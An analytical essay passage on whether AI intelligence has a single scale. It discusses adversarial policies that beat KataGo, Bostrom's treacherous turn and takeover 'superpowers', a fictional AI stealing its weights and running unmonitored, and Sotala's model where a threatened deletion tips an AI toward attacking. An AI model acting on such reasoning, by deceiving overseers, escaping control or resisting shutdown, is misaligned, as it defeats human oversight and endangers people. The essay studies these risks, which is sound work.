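The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

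Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns plenty of reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one. They were not sure that people would score highly either, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

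Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore called the original a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter calculate K for a chosen "reference machine", a general-purpose computer with its own language. If that language had a short built-in command for chess, chess would have a large weight and Deep Blue would score well. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

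Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change with the reference machine. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the change can be drastic. They start with the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, and define an environment in which its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On that machine, the original agent scores at most 0.001, and any program that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They use a similar method to show that any program, even one that does nothing, can get almost the highest score on some machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

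Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and a defender of the measure could rule them out, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for very intelligent agents. That is plausible for an agent that does well almost everywhere, for the same reason that no choice of weights could hurt the system with scores of 95, 75 and 85. It is much less plausible for today's models, which do better than people at some things and worse at others.

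### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

Even within a single game, players cannot always be ranked from worst to best. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Their program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves.

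The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules. This worked well only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against KataGo with this rule added. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

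The new opponent won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet human amateurs beat this opponent, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so no ranking of the three by strength can predict who will win in every pairing.

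People can use the trick too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the recorded games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even when KataGo started with nine extra stones on the board, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The trick also works against at least five other strong Go programs, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

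The explanation is probably self-play. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their later work, a KataGo developer wrote that rings of stones are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. What it learns from ordinary fights between groups of stones does not carry over well enough to rings, although both occur in the same game and a person would treat them as much the same.

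From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Repair | Against known attacks | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | The original attack fails | The May 2024 version lost 56% of games, even with a very deep search |
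| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Loses only a few per cent of games | Lost 42% of games, even with a very deep search |
| A different type of neural network | Still loses to the original attack | Still loses to attacks that use rings |

The repairs did make attacks harder to find and less reliable. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, reports that after the nine rounds of training, another new opponent won 81% of games when KataGo searched a modest amount but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. But most of the new attacks still used rings, in forms that a novice can easily learn to handle. Researchers do not seem to have published a test of any version later than May 2024, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

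People are still behind in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Before the match Shin said it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). He won the last game by concentrating on territory, without any trick. However, a player who knew KataGo's weakness had once beaten it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

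### What this means for risk

One striking success or failure is not enough to judge an AI, and an absurd mistake does not show that a system is harmless. KataGo's weakness is no help to an opponent who does not know about it. Go professionals had used the program for years before Wang and colleagues found the weakness, and finding it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. If an AI that was brilliant at breaking into computers attacked a hospital, knowing that it miscounts the letters in a word would not help the hospital.

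These mistakes can also be dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. KataGo's confidence just before it lost a ring suggests that a system may fail this way without warning. The expert's wins on the public server also suggest that an attack learned on a program anyone can download could work against a private one.

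A brilliant result is not evidence of broad ability, as chess programs showed long ago. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the newer example of IQ tests, on which language models can score above the human average. Their view counts against Alexandr Wang's argument from the Riemann proof, and equally against dismissing the proof because models still make silly mistakes elsewhere.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on a curve of intelligence rising over time, which requires a single scale. The objection that no such scale exists is sound against the curve but weaker against Good's argument, which depends only on the ability to design machines. Researchers could measure that ability without ranking minds by overall intelligence.

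In practice, this view matters most for how much warning people can expect. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for a machine that behaves like a person may be caught off guard. Many people expect AI to reach roughly human level before going beyond it, giving them time to notice and prepare. But even if there were a single scale, a machine could pass the human level on average while being far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, so it would never seem human. A law that applied only once AI matched people in every domain might take effect long after a system had become dangerous in one of them, or never.

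Riemer and Peter apply the same view to the break-in at Hugging Face, which they blame on a "gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and not on an emerging superintelligence. They are probably right about the cause, but the agents did not need to be superior to people in general to break in.

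## The view that only general superiority endangers everyone

The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed one company, but many of the people who fear AI most think that only a machine that outdoes people at almost everything could endanger everyone. This is why superhuman chess engines never troubled them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, explains the difference in *Keep the Future Human*. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, but those programs only play chess. People cannot predict even what kinds of things a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 will be able to do.

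A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a more exact reason in the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, a web forum post. On this account, chess engines are safe because they can do so little, however strongly they are optimized to win. A move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, plus a few for pawn promotions, and a person could check in advance that none of them would kill anyone. Nobody could check every possible output of a machine that writes text, since a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word messages.

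Wiener's war-game machine is a difficult case for this reasoning because it was narrow and needed only two outputs, to launch or to wait. A machine with few possible outputs is easy to check, but it is safe only if none of them is catastrophic.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom set out the case for fearing general superiority in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had already defended its two most philosophical premises in a paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The argument runs roughly as follows:

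1. A general intellect can plan in any domain. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end, whatever the end is.
2. Almost any final goal can go with high intelligence. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Most final goals give an agent reasons to avoid shutdown, to keep its goal unchanged, and to gain knowledge, technology and resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
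4. The first superintelligence might be so far ahead that it had a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.
5. People consist of useful matter and depend on resources that the machine could use for something else. It could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would wipe them out.

The argument's first step excludes a chess engine, which outperforms people only at chess. The conclusion is only that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, a weaker claim than many readers suppose. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a formal reconstruction of the book's reasoning, attributes a stronger thesis to Bostrom, that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. Supporting that thesis requires showing that dangerous goals are likely, not just possible.

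An obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent machine would understand morality and so behave well. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man plans his life carefully but never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, so he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild discomfort on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. Likewise, even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could apparently be a brilliant planner without being able to grasp them. This seems right, but it shows only that such a machine is possible. Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. He wrote this before language models, whose developers start by training them on an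 enormous amount of human writing.

The instrumental convergence thesis sounds most extreme when the goal is modest. An AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using more resources to recount them for as long as doing so had no downside. But getting resources usually does have some downside. Bostrom grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get resources, or for one with rivals as powerful as itself. The reasons for unlimited expansion therefore apply mainly to a machine that is already far ahead of everyone else, so the third premise depends on the fourth more than it appears to in the list.

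In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether any machine would get so far ahead. He argued that if AI made a project with a billion-dollar budget 1,000 times as productive, the project would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would produce about $10 trillion a year, a tenth of a $100 trillion world economy. He was replying to another member of the group, who had argued that the AI wouldn't need to outproduce everybody, because it could steal what others made or gain control of their armies. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize the assets of a firm that had grown so rich. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could give an AI a decisive lead, especially if it surprised the world, but without such a jump he saw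 little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Bostrom also explains why a long record of harmless machines would not reassure him. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, he imagines driverless cars that crash less as they get smarter and military robots that kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true up to a point. But an AI that can plan against its makers has a reason to behave well until they can't stop it. Bostrom calls the change in its behaviour the "treacherous turn". This doesn't require a long-standing plot. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might be helpful for years, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

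The treacherous turn creates a problem for Bostrom's own side, because if a dangerous machine would behave as well in tests as a safe one, no test result could ever count against the argument. It is more reasonable to apply the idea only to machines capable of such deception and to keep treating the behaviour of weaker ones as evidence, though this would require knowing when a machine had become capable of it.

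### Yudkowsky and Soares on smarter-than-human AI

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case with less philosophy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, they say they rely on a few simple claims and no theory of intelligence. They argue that AI will at some point acquire whatever lets people, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and will then surpass people. They add that it will probably have goals of its own and pursue them stubbornly, because stubbornness is useful in so many tasks.

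Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a critical review of their book, explains why. Training sets a model's billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them craving ice cream. They expect training to produce similarly odd goals, and they expect a superintelligence with such goals to have little use for people.

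Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish superintelligence from AI that is merely smarter than any individual person, and they concede that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. Sable, the AI in their book's fictional disaster, begins as the weaker kind. It steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only afterwards, so a law that banned only superintelligence would not have applied to Sable until after the pandemic.

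At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developers hardly test it for safety and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus found it implausible that people would be so careless with such a machine. A year later, the announcement that Claude had helped prove the hypothesis caused alarm within days, which supports Kraus on this point. The announcement does not mean that a real Sable exists, because Sable does its damage through hacking, deception and biology.

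People who accept the general argument still disagree widely about the odds. MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon take aggressive action. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. The estimates rest on different conditions, but the gap between them suggests that the argument's premises do not settle how likely extinction is.

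### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre tries to identify which machines would be dangerous without predicting their goals. In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination that so far only people have. He would forbid machines with all three at or above the level of top human experts. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying, and thinks people can build those with two if they make a major effort to manage the risks. The table applies his scheme to three kinds of system.

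| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Very low | Very low | Superhuman at one task |
| A chatbot without tools | Low | High | High |
| A research agent | Fairly high | High | High |

AlphaFold is an easy case for this view because it does not act on its results. Aguirre compares such tools to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone but is not dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

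The chatbot has two of the properties and could easily gain the third, autonomy. Its developer can turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, and so can anyone else if the company publishes the weights. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable machine that nobody could easily make autonomous. Even without autonomy, a chatbot could help someone do harm. A person who wants a new chemical weapon now needs the money to hire a team of chemists and the luck to find willing ones, and Aguirre worries that an obedient AI could replace the chemists.

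A research agent that plans a study, searches the literature, runs experiments in code and writes up the results has a good deal of all three properties. How autonomous it is depends on how often it makes mistakes. Aguirre points out that if a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish the task only about 54% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A small gain in competence can therefore make it practical to leave an agent alone for much longer, so the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre would require enormous care with systems that come close to combining all three, but he does not say how close today's research agents are.

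Aguirre also differs from Bostrom on what could go wrong. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted, because a few companies could take over much of the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly wrote in September, according to CBS News, that if the companies did manage to control superintelligence, they would have created the most intense concentration of power in history.

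### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, Aguirre's institute, the Future of Life Institute, published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (AFP, 2025). By mid-2026 there were many more, though the Future of Life Institute gives the total as 71,390 on one page and 134,015 on another. The institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the best-known signatories, including the AI researchers Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the retired admiral Mike Mullen,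 Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he expects AI to add very little to productivity over ten years, so signing does not imply a belief that superintelligence is near.

Russell said that the proposal was simply a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. That fits the wording, but the conditions are vague. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure the public's support. It is also unclear what the statement would prohibit. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin describes it as outperforming all humans at "most" of them, which a machine could do years earlier.

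The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because someone who wants regulation may be happy with a well-regulated race.

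Futurism noted that Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman did not sign the statement. It also objected that AI can do harm without reaching superintelligence, and that the statement does not make this clear. In November 2026, Common Dreams quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. The statement's main idea has nevertheless reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and would also pause other advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. The pause suggests that they do not think a ban on superintelligence would be enough.

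### Do trained models have stable goals?

Bostrom's argument assumes an agent with a final goal that it keeps. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will produce such agents, because training a machine to succeed also trains it to want success. They use "want" without implying emotion. The chess engine Stockfish wants to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, sets traps and wins.

*Chess bots do not have goals* denies that a chess engine's "trying to win" is a goal in the sense the argument needs. The phrase describes the engine's choice of moves very well, but the engine does not object when its opponent makes an illegal move, seek out more games or try to unsettle a human player. Its training rewarded only good moves in legal positions, so nothing in that training would extend the goal to the rest of the world. The MIRI staff member replied that nobody at MIRI expects chess engines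 to become dangerous. The example is meant to show that a machine can skilfully pursue one end over many steps, and a general AI might do the same in the real world. The staff member also agreed that today's general systems do not pursue their goals especially robustly, and that this may be hard to change.

This concedes a lot about present models, but the argument may not need permanent goals. Bostrom's reason for avoiding shutdown applies to any goal that extends some way into the future, so an agent with a week's work to do has a reason to keep running for that week. A task that people had set them was enough to lead the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is much harder to show that a week's task would give an agent a reason to take over the world.

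Human goals are not very stable either. Bostrom gives the example of people who do not particularly care for children but decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Humans still came to dominate other animals, so stable goals can hardly be necessary for gaining power. They matter more for Bostrom's claim that a machine would resist correction, because an agent that does not mind its goals changing has no reason to stop people from changing them.

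Whether a model's goals will be the ones its developers intended is a separate matter. Kraus objects to the comparison with evolution because evolution had no engineer watching who could pause it, set clever tests and make changes. Aguirre dismisses the claim that AI cannot have its own goals as "absolute nonsense", but he says that developers train such goals out of popular models and could just as easily train them in. If he is right, dangerous goals depend partly on developers' choices and are less inevitable than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

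### Where generality becomes dangerous

If only general superiority endangers everyone, people need a way to tell when a machine has it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer an exact test, but a boundary can be real even if it is blurred. They point out on If Anyone Builds It that computers did not start playing chess at a human level on any particular day, but had passed that level by the time they could crush the world champion.

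Yudkowsky and Soares's view of safety research, however, depends on a fairly sharp break between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that could. They argue that methods that work on the weaker AI may fail on the first AI that crosses this line, much as a spacecraft that passes every test on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus asks why the break should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that the human brain is broadly like a chimpanzee's but three or four times as large, and that it led to cities and rockets. But they admit that nobody knows whether a similar leap in AI would take only a little more scale or several new inventions. The answer could change the odds of a takeover a good deal. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, estimated that three years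 of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

Aguirre accepts that his three properties are matters of degree and that an AI may be far above people in some abilities and well below them in others. He therefore proposes limiting the number of calculations that go into a model, which regulators can measure. He would start with a cap of 10²⁷, which in March 2025 was more than anyone had used to train a model, though he calls the measure very imperfect. The cap would not restrict narrow AI. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations and training AlphaFold took about 100,000 times fewer, which puts AlphaFold some five million times below the cap. But a specialised model that could design viruses might also be far below it. Aguirre evidently recognises this problem, because he would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were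 narrow and could not act by itself.

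## The view that superiority in a few domains is enough

Aguirre's stricter rules for an expert virology system suggest a different view, that the danger depends on which domains a machine surpasses people in, not on how many. A machine that beat everyone at a thousand board games would threaten nobody, but one that was far better than people at designing viruses or breaking into computers might threaten millions, even if it was bad at everything else. On this view, a machine could be dangerous without general superiority, so it matters much less whether winning at a task makes a machine more capable in general.

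### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom feared a machine that outperforms people at almost everything, but in *Superintelligence* he also identified six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading group guide to that chapter, lists these "superpowers" and their uses.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
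| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and talking its way out of human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over the world |

Chess and pure mathematics are not on the list. By this standard, the Riemann proof is alarming only to the extent that the same skill helps with something like AI research.

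Bostrom thought that an AI with one of these abilities might use it to get others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills. This differs from transfer in the usual sense, because the AI might know nothing about persuasion and still be able to train a system that did. A rich AI could also hire experts, and a persuasive one could recruit them. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the series, says Bostrom used "direct reach" for the tasks a system can do itself, and "indirect reach" to also include what it could do by first creating another kind of intelligence. Evidence that skills transfer poorly between domains therefore counts against an AI's direct reach much more than its indirect reach.

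However, Bostrom set a very high standard for a superpower. The AI must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that domain. A program that outdid every human hacker would not qualify if the world's security teams, with all their software, could still keep up with it. An AI that met this standard in even one domain would already be close to victory, which makes the claim easier to accept but less useful as a warning.

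Members of the reading group disagreed about how much power a machine could gain from a single ability. One feared that an AI that could only trade shares might make trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on more general AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets first and make anyone who wanted shares sign for them in person, on paper. That might work if people noticed in time and could manage without electronic markets, though Samuel Butler would have doubted that they could manage.

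### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, set a lower standard. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) points out that people worry about superintelligence because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it was "dumb" in every other respect. He calls them crucial capabilities, and discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI would need to excel only along the dimensions that do damage, so Sotala rejects the argument that nobody need fear superintelligence because intelligence has no single scale.

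Sotala also considers disasters short of a takeover. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is enough to dominate the world, whereas a "major strategic advantage" is enough to endanger human society, which Sotala takes to mean serious harm across the world and at least ten million deaths. The full chapter, published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), gives the example of an AI that destroys much of humanity and is itself destroyed in the process, without ever dominating the world.

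An AI becomes a catastrophic risk in this way when its ability to attack in one crucial domain is enough to defeat the defences that exist at the time. An AI could therefore become dangerous without improving if those defences weakened. Sotala cites studies that found huge numbers of industrial control systems connected directly to the internet with no protection. The makers of WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, did not need superhuman skill. In May 2017 the program infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care.

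An AI also needs less ability to cause a catastrophe if it has more authority. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the power to launch a nuclear arsenal, and so could a mediocre AI. Armed forces have already moved some way in this direction with systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The human operator may have only a few seconds to accept or overrule the computer's plan, and Sotala thinks that may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

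To see how his scheme works, suppose that a large country's electricity company installs an AI to defend its network and balance supply. The AI is better than any human expert at computer security and mediocre at everything else.

| Part of the scheme | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source of the AI's power | One crucial capability, cyberwarfare |
| How it becomes autonomous | The company lets it act alone because it is faster and cheaper than staff |
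| Strategic advantage | Major: it could black out the country for months but could not rule it |
| Number of AIs | One |
| When it would turn against people | When attacking looks better to it than cooperating |

For the last row, Sotala uses a simple model from an earlier paper by Carl Shulman. A rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

P is the chance that the attack succeeds, and each U is how much the AI values that outcome, given its goals. The AI's decision can change while its skill stays the same. Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. If an attack has a 30% chance of success, its expected value is 30, so the AI attacks. If the company keeps manual switches that the AI cannot reach, and the chance falls to 3%, the expected value is only 3 and the AI cooperates. But if the AI then learns that the company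 will delete it next month, it may value cooperation at only 2, and would then attack even with a 3% chance of success.

The AI in this example might also hold back because a blackout would cut off its own electricity. Success might then be worth much less than 100, unless the AI could spare its own supply or rebuild what it had destroyed.

The model assumes an AI whose goals conflict with people's, so it can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is. Sotala calls that assumption the value claim and mostly leaves it aside. His main concern is that critics tend to find one implausible step in one story and then dismiss the whole danger. If there are several routes to disaster, the others remain possible after one is ruled out. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total chance of nearly 10%.

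### Carlsmith's definition and estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, follows a single route from beginning to end and estimates the chance of each step. The route begins with AI systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best people at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
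- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith refers only to "some set of tasks", which puts him among those who think a few domains are enough. A machine could be far worse than people at cooking, poetry and chess and still have advanced capability, but AlphaZero lacks it because winning at Go gives nobody much power. The other two properties require considerable breadth, since an AI cannot foresee what would follow from gaining power without knowing a lot about people, money and institutions. The machine he describes therefore falls between the electricity company's AI and Bostrom's superintelligence in breadth. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that his broader case, that creating agents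 much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire", may depend on machines that replace more human abilities than this definition requires.

The argument has six steps, all of which must happen by 2070. The middle column gives the chance of each step, assuming every earlier step has happened. Each running total is the step's chance multiplied by the running total above it.

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
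|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
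| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier ones because the steps are connected. For instance, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, a permanent loss of control would be more likely than it looks today. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent would make the overall estimate too low.

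Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had called the first figure "highly-unstable", and it does change a lot with the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five chances raises the result to about 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to about 2%. Few people could defend a guess about 2070 to within ten points, so the table is more useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who thinks companies will refuse to use untrustworthy systems can put a low number on that step and keep the rest.

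Carlsmith's estimate covers only disasters in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. It leaves out, for example, a terrorist attack carried out with an obedient AI, so it would understate the total danger from AI even if every number in the table were right.

### Drexler's AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubted that anyone would need to put all these abilities into one machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected developers to automate one task after another until AI services together could do practically everything, including developing new services. He called this comprehensive AI services. In an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI without suggesting an agent. Agents would be among the products, but the whole collection would not be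 an agent.

A drug company, for example, might use one AI service to read the scientific literature, another to propose molecules, a third to predict which of them are poisonous and a fourth to design the clinical trial. Employees would choose the disease and approve the trial. If the company needed something that no service could do, another service would develop a new one that could. Together the services would do what a general system would do, even though each may be useless outside its own task.

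This arrangement seems to lower the risk of a takeover. No service needs all three of Carlsmith's properties, and a service that stops when it finishes its task has little reason to resist shutdown. Companies can also check one service's work with another built by different people.

But the abilities still exist, and anyone who can combine the services in the right sequence can use them. Drexler accepts that they could strengthen malicious people and make it easier to build the kind of agent he hoped to avoid. People might also give the services increasing authority. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI systems that start out narrow, until the systems make all the decisions and society depends on them. Dividing general intelligence into services therefore reduces the danger from any one machine's goals, but spreads the risk of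 misuse and dependence among many more people and institutions.

Drexler's model fits how companies use AI better than it fits how they build it. Companies give agents limited tasks and have them check each other, but the agents are often copies of one general-purpose model. Copies are likely to miss the same errors, so their checks are less useful than those of services developed separately.

### Where the intention comes from

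A program that can design a deadly virus harms nobody if it sits unused on a laboratory computer. Superiority in one domain doesn't give a machine a reason to hurt people, so the intention to cause harm still has to come from someone or something.

This objection has a lot of historical support, some of it from Sotala's own chapter. Intention has been a real barrier to disaster for decades. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year, and American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity. Sotala attributes the absence of such a disaster to the values of the people in charge, not to any lack of ability.

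The barrier to massacres using viruses has held partly because few people had the ability to carry one out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the world's five billion adults, or one in a million, would like to do so. If one adult in 100,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.05. If an AI gives that skill to one adult in a hundred, the expected number is 50. The real increase would be smaller, since an attacker also needs materials, money and luck, but the barrier would still weaken without any change in people's intentions.

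The example also shows that a system can be dangerous without having all three properties in Carlsmith's definition. An attacker who can plan and who understands power needs only the advanced capability from the machine. Carlsmith's definition is right for a machine that seeks power by itself, but it is too strict as a general test of danger.

Harm can also occur without anyone intending it. Wiener's war-game machine and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had only the goals that people gave them. So the objection is correct that skill in a single domain is not enough to cause disaster, but a malicious user or a badly chosen goal can make that skill disastrous without general superiority.

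### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have built their safety rules around this view. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. A common feature is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Companies generally set these thresholds for one domain at a time, so a model can cross one without being better than people overall.

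OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the simplest design, with three domains that each have a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In the post introducing its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one from start to finish without people |
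| Computer security | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or speeds it up about fivefold for several months |

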